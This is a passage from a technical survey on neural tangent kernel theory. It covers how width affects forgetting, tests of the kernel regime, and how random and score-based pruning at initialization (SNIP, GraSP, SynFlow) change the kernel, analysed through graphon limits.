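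In ten-layer wide residual networks trained on sequences of image classes, the effect of width on forgetting depended on the length of training. Forgetting is the drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, so a network that falls from 60% to 50% forgets less than one that falls from 90% to 70%. After 5 passes through each task, wider networks forgot less, but mainly because they had learned less. After 50 passes, extra width no longer reduced forgetting, and the weights still moved substantially at widths beyond those used in practice.

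Wenger and colleagues limit their conclusions to the NTK parameterization and to architectures in current use. Theory may well give a good description of wider networks or of other parameterizations, such as μP. The main bandit experiments used PyTorch's default parameterization rather than the NTK one, but a check on one dataset gave similar results with the NTK parameterization.

### Recent evidence for and against

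Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, tested the equivalence between trained networks and NTK regression on simulated data that should favor it. They drew 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates, generated labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was itself an NTK, and used two thirds of the points for training. Over 50 trials, kernel regression with the matching NTK had an average error of 0.063. Networks of width 10,000 had errors of 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two.

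Even at infinite width, a single network should do somewhat worse than kernel regression, because training does not fully remove the network's random initial function from its predictions. If the one-layer network starts as the kernel assumes, its initial function has a smaller covariance than the labels. What remains of that function can then at most double the squared error, which would raise the error itself from 0.063 to about 0.09, so the random start cannot explain an error of 0.2.

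Incomplete training might explain why the trained networks missed the patterns with small eigenvalues, because an infinitely wide network stopped too early would miss them too. Liu and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of passes, 3,000 for networks with one hidden layer and 6,000 for networks with two, and did not report the final training loss.

Their other two arguments are weaker. They note that a second hidden layer improved the network by 7% but hardly changed the kernel's error. However, the deeper network also trained twice as long. They also find it suspicious that the Gaussian process kernel of an untrained network predicts as well as the NTK, since an untrained network has learned nothing. But regression with that kernel uses the training labels and corresponds to training only the last layer. In the 2020 experiments by Lee and colleagues, this kernel often did slightly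 better than the NTK on real images.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers evidence in favor of fixed kernels. In in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In the paper's version, each input contains several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = β · xᵢ plus noise, followed by a new x, and the model has to predict β · x. The vector β defines the task, and training uses only a fixed list of tasks.

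The best strategy on the training data is to memorize the list and find the task that fits the examples. To handle a new task, the model has to estimate β from the examples instead. Turnbull and Simon show that kernel regression with a rotation-invariant kernel learns simple polynomials first, and that one of them nearly does this job:

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The sum of yᵢxᵢ points roughly along β, so its dot product with x approximates the answer up to a constant. Kernel regression needs about 8,000 training inputs to learn this term when each input contains 16 examples in eight dimensions. With much more data, it adds higher-degree terms that move its predictions toward the memorized tasks, and the error on new tasks rises again.

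Experiments on networks with a frozen first layer showed this rise and fall. With five examples in four dimensions, the error on new tasks dropped after 100,000 to a million training inputs and rose again after about 10 million.

The theory also made a correct prediction about transformers, which can learn features. It implies that memorization depends on statistics of the task list beyond its mean and covariance. When Turnbull and Simon removed the fourth-order statistics from a list of 256 tasks, a 12-layer transformer kept handling new tasks throughout training, whereas one trained on an ordinary list eventually memorized the list.

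The experiments show that a fixed kernel is enough for one simple form of in-context learning. They do not test whether a transformer behaves like its own NTK, and several used a kernel built for this task to reduce the data needed. Turnbull and Simon say that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

### Which predictions hold at which width

The table groups the comparisons by what the kernel predicts. Widths are in neurons for fully connected networks and in channels for convolutional ones.

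| Prediction | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss curves | 2,048 neurons with 256 images; 1,024 channels with 50,000 images; 64 channels for the first 140 batches | 64 channels after that |
| Final outputs | 8,192 neurons with 128 examples, averaged over 100 starts | 128 neurons and about ten times as many; possibly 10,000 neurons in the simulation |
| Test accuracy | 2,048 neurons, averaged over 64 starts | 512 channels, with or without pooling |
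| Scaling with data | None in these experiments | 16 to 1,024 channels |
| Uncertainty | Spread over random starts at 8,192 neurons with 128 examples | Error bars at 128 neurons; exploration in bandits at 100 and 1,024 neurons |

Which of the two columns a network falls in depends on both its width and the amount of training data. The fully connected networks whose outputs followed the theory had 8 and 64 neurons per layer per training example. The residual network with 1,024 channels is an exception, because it followed its linearized version even though it had about 50 images per channel.

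Agreement in test accuracy is also a much weaker result than agreement in outputs. The fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 had about 22 images per neuron, and their average matched the kernel's accuracy of 58%. Two classifiers that are each right 58% of the time can disagree on up to 84% of the images. Matching accuracy is therefore not enough for a method that uses the kernel to explain individual predictions.

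## What random pruning does to the kernel

The simplest way to prune a network at initialization is to keep each weight independently with probability c and set the rest to zero. This mask doesn't depend on the weights or the data, so its effect on the kernel is easy to calculate. Masks that favor certain connections or come from training need other arguments.

### One pruned layer

Take the network with one hidden layer again, and prune only its output weights:

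f(x; θ) = (1/√n) Σⱼ mⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ · x),

where mⱼ is 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise. The derivatives with respect to vⱼ and wⱼ each gain a factor mⱼ. If Tⱼ is what neuron j contributed to the dense kernel, the new kernel is

Θ₀(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ mⱼ² Tⱼ.

The mask is independent of the weights and mⱼ² averages c, so the expected kernel is c times the dense one. Replacing mⱼ with mⱼ/√c multiplies every term by 1/c, which makes the expected kernel equal to the dense one.

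The factor 1/√c has to stay in the formula for the network, where it also enlarges the gradients. Dividing the stored weights vⱼ by √c once, before training, restores only the part of the kernel that comes from the gradients for wⱼ, because only those gradients contain vⱼ. For the ReLU and inputs of length one, the average kernel is then uκ₀(u) + cκ₁(u), which is not a multiple of the dense kernel. At c = 0.1, the kernel value for two inputs 60° apart, divided by the diagonal value, is 0.36, compared with 0.47 for the dense kernel.

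Raising the learning rate of the output weights by a factor of 1/c corrects this. Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024), in *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, find the same two corrections for gradient descent, with the initial variance and the learning rate of a pruned layer both growing as 1/c. They derive these differently, by requiring activations, gradients and the effect of each update to keep their size as the density changes.

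A neuron that loses its only output weight no longer affects the network's output, so pruning the output layer leaves a narrower dense network with about cn neurons. Pruning between hidden layers keeps the neurons but leaves each with fewer inputs.

### Several layers

A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 weight matrices. In a ReLU network without biases, pruning all but the first matrix so that each keeps a fraction c of its weights multiplies the kernel by c^L. When L = 3, for example, the part of the kernel that comes from the third matrix picks up three factors of c. The signal entering that matrix has passed through one pruned matrix, which multiplies the signal's covariance by c. The gradient has passed back through another, which contributes a second c. The third comes from the matrix itself, which has kept only a fraction c of its weights. The parts from the other matrices are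 also multiplied by c³, so the whole kernel is too.

This argument requires an activation function that scales with its input, meaning φ(sz) = sφ(z) for positive s. The ReLU has this property, so shrinking its inputs by a common factor leaves the same neurons active and shrinks their outputs by the same factor. Unpruned biases would break this scaling because they stay the same size while the weighted sums shrink.

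With tanh, pruning changes the kernel's shape as well as its size, because the kernel combines outputs and slopes, which change by different factors. If a tanh neuron's weighted sum has variance 1, pruning its inputs to c = 0.1 lowers that variance to 0.1. The mean squared output then falls from 0.39 to 0.084, a factor of about 5 instead of 10, because the neuron saturates less. The mean squared slope rises from 0.46 to 0.85, whereas a ReLU's would stay the same.

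At initialization, the infinitely wide pruned tanh network behaves like a dense one with a smaller weight variance. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023) proved in *Beyond IID weights* that untrained networks with a broad class of random weights, including some structured sparse ones, converge to the same Gaussian process if their weight variances are equal.

In a deep network, this smaller variance can prevent training. A tanh network without biases is critical at σ² = 1. Keeping half the weights lowers χ, the factor by which each layer changes the expected squared gradient, to at most 0.5, so less than a millionth of the squared gradient remains after 20 layers. *Robust Pruning at Initialization* (Hayou, Ton and colleagues, 2020) shows that pruning moves fully connected and convolutional networks off the edge of chaos and that rescaling the surviving weights layer by layer brings them back.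 For a random mask, the rescaling factor is again 1/√c, and with it the expected kernel of a wide tanh network also matches the dense network's.

### Yang and Wang's theorems

*On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks* (Yang and Wang, 2023) turns this calculation into two theorems about fully connected ReLU networks at initialization. In the first, the pruned network's kernel converges to c^L times the dense network's infinite-width kernel as the layer widths go to infinity one after another. Scaling each pruned layer by 1/√c makes it converge to the dense kernel itself. The proof simplifies the backward pass by drawing a fresh copy of the weights for it.

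The second theorem drops that simplification and gives a sufficient width. After rescaling, the pruned kernel is within (L + 1)ε of its limit, with high probability, for any two inputs of length at most one if

n ≥ C × max( L⁶/(cε⁴), L²/(c²ε²) ),

where C hides constants and logarithms. The first term grows linearly with the inverse density 1/c and the second quadratically. The first is larger whenever c exceeds ε²/L⁴. With three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, that means any density above roughly 1 in 8,000, so the requirement is linear at most densities of practical interest. The quadratic term comes from the backward pass, and Yang and Wang leave open whether it is necessary. At c = 1 the bound matches the one by Arora and colleagues up to logarithms.

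Their measurements suggest that the width only needs to grow linearly with 1/c. They started from a dense network of width 1,024 and widened it in proportion to 1/c as they lowered the density c, and the average deviation from the infinite-width kernel did not increase. In a separate test at c = ½, the average kernel of a network with three hidden layers approached the dense limit as the width rose from 32 to 8,192.

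### How much pruning adds to the fluctuations

The one-layer case shows where the factor 1/c comes from. Let T be a neuron's contribution to the dense kernel and let r = E[T²]/E[T]². Pruning and rescaling leave the mean of each contribution unchanged but divide its mean square by c. The relative variance of the kernel is therefore

(r/c − 1)/n,

compared with (r − 1)/n for the dense network.

With r = 3, the value for the square of a Gaussian variable, and a width of 10,000, the dense kernel has a relative error (standard deviation divided by mean) of 1.4%. At c = 0.1 the error is 5.4%, and bringing it back to 1.4% takes 145,000 neurons. For the full kernel of the ReLU network on a single input, r is 4. The error is then 1.7% for the dense kernel and 6.2% at c = 0.1, and bringing it back to 1.7% takes 130,000 neurons.

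Most of the 5.4% error comes from having only about 1,000 neurons left, since a dense network of that width has an error of 4.5%. The rest comes from randomness in how many neurons remain. A mask that kept exactly 1,000 neurons would remove this second part, and 100,000 neurons would then be enough to match the dense error.

Pruning between hidden layers adds far less noise. Every neuron has its own mask, and the kernel averages over all of them. In the ReLU layers discussed earlier, each dense layer multiplied the signal's squared length by a random factor of variance 5/n. With a pruned and rescaled layer the variance is approximately

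(1/n) × [5 + 36(1 − c)/(cn)].

At width 10,000 and c = 0.1, the bracket rises only from 5 to 5.03. Yang and Wang's proof still requires a width proportional to 1/c in these layers, because it relies on the signal into every neuron being close to its limit, which is a stricter condition than is necessary for the average to be close.

The bracket depends on cn, the average number of inputs each neuron keeps. At low density, with ten inputs per neuron, the bracket is about 8.6, and the neurons are also no longer close to Gaussian. If the density falls in proportion to 1/n, the number of inputs per neuron stays fixed as the network widens, so the network does not approach the dense limit. Dey and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scaling rules, which they derive by letting the number of surviving weights per neuron go to infinity.

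### Slower learning of the same function

Random pruning changes how fast an infinitely wide ReLU network learns but not, on average, the function it learns, because a constant factor in the kernel does not affect the final predictor. In the example with training inputs at 0° and 60°, pruning the output weights to c = 0.1 divides both eigenvalues by ten. The pruned network takes until t = 10 to reach the outputs that the dense network reached at t = 1, and its average prediction at −60° is still 0.62. With three layers pruned to this density, training takes 1,000 times as long unless one raises the learning rate or rescales the weights.

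The theory therefore predicts no loss of accuracy at any fixed density, even if only one weight in a thousand remains, provided that the network is wide enough and trains for long enough. A single pruned network may come slightly closer to kernel regression than the dense one, because pruning without rescaling also shrinks the random starting function. In the example, the standard deviation of the prediction at −60° falls from 0.75 to 0.24.

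In a ReLU network without biases, leaving out the rescaling multiplies the output by exactly c^(L/2), which plays the role of the constant α in lazy training. Three pruned layers at c = 0.1 give α ≈ 0.03, so at finite width, besides training more slowly, the unrescaled network may learn features that the rescaled one does not.

Language models show a similar change in the best learning rate. Dey and colleagues trained transformers with fixed random masks and found that as the density fell, activations shrank and the best learning rate rose. When they scaled both the initial variance and the learning rate in inverse proportion to the density, the best base learning rate stayed near 2⁻⁶ at all densities. Neither correction was enough alone. At a density of 1 in 128, the corrected model's loss was 11.9% lower than that of a model with the standard parameterization and settings tuned for dense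 networks.

The right learning-rate correction is less clear for masks that change during training. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) divides the dense learning rate by c, while *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) divides it by √c. At c = 1/8, the first rule multiplies the rate by 8 and the second by about 2.8. Dey and colleagues found that their rule overcorrected for changing masks, whose surviving weights no longer follow a Gaussian distribution.

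### Accuracy of randomly pruned networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, trained randomly pruned residual networks from scratch and compared several ways of dividing the surviving weights among the layers. The ERK rule gives larger layers a lower density. Another copies each layer's density from SNIP, a gradient-based pruning method, but places the surviving weights at random within the layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

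| Network and dataset | Density | Dense | Pruned, ERK | Pruned, SNIP densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.37 | 91.57 | 91.86 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.14 | 93.21 | 93.27 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.34 | 93.46 | 93.27 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40% | 78.11 | 76.28 | 77.55 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30% | 78.11 | 74.50 | 76.81 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15% | 78.11 | 68.93 | 73.48 |

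Small networks lost accuracy even when they kept 80% or 90% of their weights, while the largest ones on CIFAR-10 matched the dense accuracy with 30% to 40% of theirs. Widening ResNet-20 closed the gap between sparse and dense accuracy much as adding layers did. Yang and Wang saw the same trend with width, and their widest ResNet-20, with 128 channels, stayed within 1 percentage point of its dense accuracy at 86.6% sparsity.

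The effect of width matches the kernel prediction, but the theory doesn't explain why extra depth should also help. Liu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that large networks still have more weights than they need after pruning. These networks also reach over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the infinite-width kernels discussed earlier, so they are probably not in the kernel regime.

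The ImageNet results contradict the prediction more directly. In the infinite-width limit, the density of each layer contributes only a constant factor, so dividing the weights differently among the layers should not affect accuracy. At 15% density, the accuracy of two networks with different divisions differed by 4.6 percentage points, and both were well below the accuracy of the dense network.

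Part of the loss may come from poor tuning, because the sparse and dense networks used the same initial learning rate. But tuning does not always remove the loss. Even with their corrected settings, Dey and colleagues measured lower accuracy at lower densities in a language model with 610 million parameters before pruning. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 0.48 when dense, 0.46 at 50% density and 0.44 at 25%. Random guessing would score 0.30.

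### Wide and sparse or narrow and dense

A pruned network has fewer weights than a dense one of the same width. In *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) instead kept the number of weights constant by widening networks while pruning them at random. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Width is the number of channels in the first layer, and every sparse network has 11.7 million weights, as many as the narrowest dense one.

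| Width | Density of the sparse network | Dense accuracy | Sparse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 68.03% | the same network |
| 90 | 51% | 69.11% | 69.56% |
| 128 | 26% | 70.22% | 70.02% |
| 181 | 13% | 70.91% | 70.66% |
| 256 | 6% | 71.89% | 70.53% |

At widths 128 and 181, the sparse networks achieved about 91% of the dense networks' improvement, although the dense networks had four and eight times as many weights, respectively. At width 256 the share fell to 65%, and accuracy on the training data also fell, which suggests that the network had become harder to train.

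A fully connected network with 3,970 weights and one hidden layer benefited even more. Its accuracy on MNIST rose from about 90% with 5 dense neurons to 96.3% with 80 or 160 sparse ones. The best networks kept over 80% of their output weights, and most of the pruning was in the first layer. This fits the calculation above, since a neuron without output weights contributes nothing to the output. Widening also raised the accuracy of a network without an activation function, to 92.7%. Such a network can compute only linear functions at any width, so the ability to represent more functions cannot fully explain the benefit of widening.

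Golubeva and colleagues conjectured that the wide networks do better because their kernel at initialization is closer to the infinite-width kernel. They calculated this distance for the kernel of the output weights alone, in a ReLU network with d inputs and one hidden layer, pruned at random and rescaled. For random inputs and cd much larger than 1, the mean squared distance is approximately

(1/4d) × [ ¼(1/√c − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²) ].

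The first term comes from pruning the input weights and does not depend on width. Each neuron receives its own random subset of the d inputs, and averaging over neurons does not reproduce the result of using all d. The second term is the usual random fluctuation and vanishes as the width grows. At c = 0.1, with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 10,000 neurons, the first term is about 17 times the second, which is why Yang and Wang leave the input layer unpruned.

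If the number of weights is fixed, widening the network shrinks the second term but lowers c, which enlarges the first. The distance is smallest near c = √(cn/4d), where cn is the width of the dense network with the same number of weights. For a dense width of 8, that gives a density of 5% and a width of about 160. Golubeva and colleagues trained networks of this size on 2,048 MNIST images and found that the width with the lowest test error was close to the one with the smallest kernel distance.

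The match is striking, but it comes from one small architecture and a kernel that describes training only the last layer. The conjecture also cannot hold for all networks, since Vyas and colleagues found cases in which test error rose as a network widened and approached its kernel limit. The sparse ResNet-18's gains may therefore have a different cause.

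## Structured pruning and the graphon kernel

Random masks are easy to analyze because every connection is equally likely to be kept. Most methods for pruning at initialization instead score the weights and remove those that seem least useful. Some neurons then keep many more connections than others, so a single density c no longer describes the mask.

### Three ways of scoring weights

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) scores each weight by how strongly its presence affects the loss. It multiplies the weight w by a switch that is 1 if the weight is kept and 0 if it is removed. The score is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, which is |w ∂ℒ/∂w| by the chain rule. SNIP can calculate the scores for all weights from one batch of training examples, and it keeps the weights with the highest scores. A connection from an input that is zero throughout the batch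 scores zero, so it is among the first removed. When Lee and colleagues used only images of the digit 0 for the batch, the remaining connections in the first layer traced the shape of a 0.

GraSP prunes to preserve the gradient instead of the loss. Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, argue that the loss of an untrained network isn't worth preserving because it is no better than chance. The squared length of the gradient g is the rate at which gradient flow lowers the loss. Setting a weight w to zero changes this rate by about −2w(Hg), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and (Hg) is the entry of the product for w. GraSP removes the weights whose removal would raise the rate most or lower it least. Its masks are uneven for much the same reason as SNIP's, because Hg depends on the inputs and on how strongly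 each neuron influences the output.

SynFlow, introduced by Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, scores weights without using data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. In a ReLU network without biases, a weight's score is the total strength of all paths from input to output that run through it, where a path's strength is the product of the absolute weights along it. SynFlow removes the lowest-scoring weights a few at a time and recalculates the scores after each round. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) use 100 rounds when they compare it with other methods in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*. A neuron that loses connections early has fewer paths running through it, which lowers the scores of its remaining connections,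 so many neurons eventually lose all of them.

These methods also prune some layers more than others. Tanaka and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks without biases, SynFlow's scores add up to the same total in every layer. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, the million weights between the hidden layers have the same total score as the 1,000 output weights, so their average score is 1,000 times lower. SNIP and GraSP scores roughly follow the same rule. At 99% sparsity, Wang and colleagues saw SNIP remove nearly all the weights of one layer, which blocks the signal. SynFlow's repeated rounds prevent this because the weights left in a shrinking layer each get a larger share of the total.

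### From masks to graphons

A mask between two layers is a bipartite graph in which each surviving weight links a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next. Pham and colleagues proposed in 2025 that these graphs approach a graphon as the network widens. A graphon is a function G(u, v) that gives the probability of a connection from a neuron at position v to a neuron at position u, where positions in each layer run from 0 to 1. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so one may first sort them, for instance by their number of connections.

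Comparing a mask with a graphon entry by entry would not work. Every entry of a random mask with density 0.2 is 0 or 1, so none ever gets close to 0.2. The cut distance compares averages over blocks instead:

d(G, G′) = max over S, T of |∫ₛ ∫ₜ (G(u, v) − G′(u, v)) dv du|,

where S and T can be any sets of positions in the two layers. One then takes the smallest value over all ways of ordering the neurons. For a random mask this distance to the constant 0.2 does shrink to zero with width, because every large block contains close to 20% of its possible connections.

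The graphon limit hypothesis is that, for a given architecture, pruning method and density, each layer's masks converge to a fixed graphon in this distance. Pham and colleagues tested it on random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, in networks with four or five layers and widths of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. They generated 100 masks per setting at sparsities of 70%, 80% and 90%, leaving out the input and output layers. They sorted the neurons by number of connections, divided the mask into a 64 × 64 grid and averaged the density in each cell.

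Random pruning gave a nearly uniform grid, while SNIP and GraSP gave a smooth gradient, densest between well-connected neurons. SynFlow produced a dense block with sharp edges and left a large share of the neurons unconnected. For every method, the distance to the width-2,000 grid fell steadily as the width grew.

That steady fall is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because a pattern that kept drifting in proportion to the logarithm of the width, without converging, would also get closer to the pattern at width 2,000. Sorting also contributes to the fall. In a random mask with density 0.2, the number of connections per neuron has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean at width 100, but only 4.5% at width 2,000. Sorting turns this variation into a gradient even where the underlying probabilities are equal, so part of the measured convergence is this artificial gradient fading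 as width increases.

### A proof for a simplified case

The hypothesis is still unproved in general, but Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, proved it for scores that factorize. They assume that the score of the connection from input i to neuron j is

pᵢ qⱼ |ξᵢⱼ|,

where pᵢ depends only on the input, qⱼ only on the neuron, and ξᵢⱼ is independent noise. Pruning keeps the connection if the score exceeds a threshold τ. If the p's, the q's and the threshold settle down as the layers grow, the masks converge to

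G(u, v) = Prob(p(v) q(u) |ξ| > τ).

With Gaussian noise, a connection with pq = τ has a 32% probability of surviving. Doubling pq raises this to 62%, and halving it lowers it to 5%.

SNIP approximately fits this form in a network with one hidden layer and a single training example. Its score is proportional to |xᵢ| × |vⱼ φ′(hⱼ)| × |wᵢⱼ|, where hⱼ is the weighted sum entering neuron j and vⱼ is the neuron's output weight. In a ReLU network, about half of the neurons are inactive on that example, so they lose all their connections. In simulations, averaged SNIP masks looked identical to the predicted graphon at widths of about 2,000 and above.

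However, SNIP normally computes its scores on a batch. Each score then contains the absolute value of a sum over examples, whose terms each depend on both the input and the neuron, so the score no longer splits into two factors. The theorem also requires the number of inputs to grow with the width, and it covers SynFlow only for one round of pruning instead of 100.

Different pruning methods can have the same limiting graphon. In the one-example case, GraSP with absolute values has the same graphon as SNIP, because its scores become a constant multiple of SNIP's. The original GraSP keeps only one sign of the score, and its graphon has a more gradual boundary. Random pruning and magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest initial weights, both have a constant graphon.

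The 2026 paper describes SNIP's uneven masks as implicit feature selection. In the case it proves, however, the factor for an input is just |xᵢ|. The label affects all scores equally, so it doesn't change which connections survive, and SNIP keeps more connections from large inputs whether or not they are relevant. In the sparse parity task every input is +1 or −1, so SNIP with one example would treat them all alike. With a batch of examples, the labels can affect which connections survive.

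### The kernel of a graphon

To derive a kernel, Pham and colleagues replace the mask with a change in the variance of the initial weights. Where the graphon equals 0.1, for example, the mask would keep a tenth of the weights. They instead keep all the weights and give each a tenth of the usual variance. In a wide layer, both versions pass on the same average signal.

The recursion for the dense kernel then carries over, except that every quantity depends on the neuron's position. Let Gₗ be the graphon of weight matrix l. For two inputs, the weighted sums a and b at position u in layer l have covariance

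Aˡ(u) = ∫ Gₗ(u, v) Σˡ⁻¹(v) dv,

and from them follow

Σˡ(u) = E[φ(a) φ(b)],  Dˡ(u) = E[φ′(a) φ′(b)].

The gradients pass backward through the same graphons:

Bˡ(u) = Dˡ(u) ∫ Gₗ₊₁(s, u) Bˡ⁺¹(s) ds,

starting from 1 at the output. For the first matrix, the integral over v is a sum over the inputs. The kernel adds up the contributions of all L + 1 weight matrices:

Θ = Σₗ ∬ Bˡ(u) Gₗ(u, v) Σˡ⁻¹(v) dv du.

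The middle factor Gₗ(u, v) appears because training changes only the surviving weights, which are a fraction Gₗ(u, v) of those between the two positions. The formula in the 2025 paper omits this factor and the contribution of the output weights. Without the middle factor, the formula counts the removed weights as trained, so it describes a network in which all weights are present and trainable but start out small.

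### Two blocks of neurons

One example is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and no biases. Pruning leaves the first weight matrix intact and keeps 20% of the weights between the hidden layers and 20% of the output weights. The second hidden layer has a busy half, whose neurons keep 36% of their incoming weights, and a quiet half, whose neurons keep 4%.

The weighted sums then have 0.36 times their dense variance in the busy half and 0.04 times in the quiet half. Because a ReLU's output scales with its input, the busy half carries 90% of the squared signal. The similarity between two inputs, relative to their size, is still the same at every position, so the factors Dˡ do not depend on position either. Every part of the kernel therefore shrinks by the same number, the average over the second layer of

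(fraction of incoming weights kept) × (fraction of output weights kept).

The table gives this number for several masks, all with the same total of surviving weights.

| Incoming weights kept (busy, quiet) | Output weights kept (busy, quiet) | Kernel relative to dense | Training time relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 0.040 | 25 |
| 36%, 4% | 20%, 20% | 0.040 | 25 |
| 36%, 4% | 36%, 4% | 0.066 | 15 |
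| 40%, 0% | 40%, 0% | 0.080 | 12.5 |
| 36%, 4% | 4%, 36% | 0.014 | 69 |

Uneven incoming connections alone do not change training speed. Training speeds up if the neurons that receive many connections also send many, and slows down if they send few. In the fourth row, which resembles a SynFlow mask, half of the neurons are removed and training is twice as fast as with uniform pruning.

For two inputs 60° apart, this network's dense kernel has eigenvalues of 4.35 and 1.65. Every mask in the table preserves their ratio of 2.64, so the infinitely wide network learns the same function on average in all five cases.

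The same argument works at any depth. In a ReLU network without biases whose first weight matrix is unpruned, pruning the later matrices according to any set of graphons multiplies the infinite-width kernel by a single number, the fraction of paths from the first hidden layer to the output that survive. With constant graphons this fraction is c^L, which matches the result for random pruning.

Pruning the first matrix can change the learned function, because it changes how much each input counts. Suppose the mask keeps 36% of the connections from half the pixels and 4% from the other half, regardless of the receiving neuron. Up to a constant factor, the pruned network's kernel is then the dense kernel applied to images with those halves scaled by 0.6 and 0.2. If two images match in the less-pruned half, are orthogonal in the other, and have equal norms in both halves, pruning a network with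 one hidden layer raises their kernel value, divided by the diagonal, from 0.47 to 0.84. If they match only in the more-pruned half, it falls to 0.21.

Which inputs the mask keeps also affects which functions a network can represent. If a target depends on k inputs, a layer of n neurons that randomly keeps a fraction c of its connections has on average ncᵏ neurons connected to all k. With 10,000 neurons, c = 0.1 and k = 3, that is only ten neurons. If the mask kept 30% of the connections from those three inputs, there would be 270. Pham and colleagues (2026) prove that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of k inputs if the number of neurons connected to all k grows without bound. The theorem does not show that training would find the approximation.

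### Comparison with trained networks

To compare the kernel with actual training, Pham and colleagues pruned networks with four hidden layers of width 1,024 using random pruning, SNIP and SynFlow, at sparsities from 50% to 95%. They trained each network on MNIST three times with Adam, an adaptive optimizer, and recorded the loss over the first 200 steps. For the kernel, they generated masks from the estimated graphons and used a batch of 1,024 images. They then calculated four measures of its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …:

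- the decay rate α, from fitting λₖ ∝ k^(−α)
- the effective rank, which is the sum of all eigenvalues divided by λ₁
- the spectral gap λ₁/λ₂
- the share of the five largest eigenvalues in the total.

With random pruning, all four measures stayed about the same at every sparsity. With SNIP and SynFlow, higher sparsity concentrated the kernel in its leading eigenvalues and lowered the effective rank and the spectral gap. Networks pruned with these two methods also reduced their training loss faster at first than randomly pruned networks with the same sparsity. Pham and colleagues attribute the faster start to the stronger leading eigenvalues.

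The experiment shows that the two differences occur together, but not that one causes the other. All four measures are ratios, so none depends on the overall size of the kernel. Yet size alone can explain a difference in speed under gradient flow, as the two-block example shows. SynFlow keeps strong paths, which should make its kernel larger than random pruning's. Adam partly compensates for small gradients, which further complicates the comparison.

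The change in the ratios is puzzling because the estimated graphons describe only the masks between hidden layers, and in an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, such masks cannot change any of the four measures. The change may come from the finite width, from how the calculation treated the first layer, or from the missing factor in the formula. Without that factor, an uneven mask shrinks the parts of the kernel by different amounts, which changes the ratios between eigenvalues.

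The results also cover only the start of training on one easy dataset. They do not include test accuracy, and the theory covers fully connected networks but not yet convolutional networks or transformers.

For generalization, the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the classification error that grows with √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/N), for labels y and N training examples. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with networks of width 4,096, yᵀΘ⁻¹y was much lower for SNIP's graphon than for a constant one at densities of 20% and 40%, but the two were close at 70% and 80%. Halving every entry of the kernel doubles yᵀΘ⁻¹y, so a smaller kernel has a worse bound even if it leads to exactly the same predictions. The comparison therefore does not show that SNIP's masks generalize better.

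### Same graphon, different kernel

The theory assumes the mask is chosen independently of the weights, but SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all tend to keep large weights. Keeping the largest 10% of Gaussian weights by magnitude preserves 44% of their total variance, while keeping a random 10% preserves 10%.

In a ReLU network with three hidden layers and a complete first matrix, randomly pruning the other three matrices to 10% multiplies every part of the kernel by 0.001. Magnitude pruning multiplies the first matrix's part by 0.44³, or about 0.085, and each of the other parts by 0.1 × 0.44², or about 0.019. The resulting kernel is much larger than under random pruning. It also has a different shape, because the first matrix's part is more than four times as large relative to the others. Both methods have the same constant graphon, so the graphon alone does not determine the kernel.

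Proving that masks converge therefore does not prove that the kernel converges. The 2026 paper assumes that the kernel converges at initialization and stays constant over a fixed training time, and sketches what a proof would require.

The density also has to stay constant as the network widens. If it falls to zero, every method's masks converge to the same empty graphon, whatever pattern the connections form. The mask also has to stay fixed during training. Pham and colleagues suggest that a time-varying graphon might describe methods that keep moving connections, but they have not developed this idea.

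Frankle and colleagues tested whether the pattern of a layer's mask affects final accuracy. They randomly shuffled each layer's mask, which keeps the layer's density but makes the graphon constant. For SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning at initialization, accuracy on image classification stayed the same or improved. This fits the kernel calculation, in which masks between hidden layers affect only the speed of learning. The first layer's mask also could not select individual pixels, because the networks were convolutional and their input had only three color channels.

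Layer densities did affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network VGG-16 kept its full accuracy up to 59% sparsity with SNIP or SynFlow, but only up to 20% with random pruning that gave every layer the same density. Infinite-width theory does not explain this effect, either here or in the ImageNet experiments on random pruning. On the same network, magnitude pruning after training kept full accuracy up to 93.1% sparsity, and shuffling its mask did reduce accuracy.

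## Masks chosen by the kernel or learned in training

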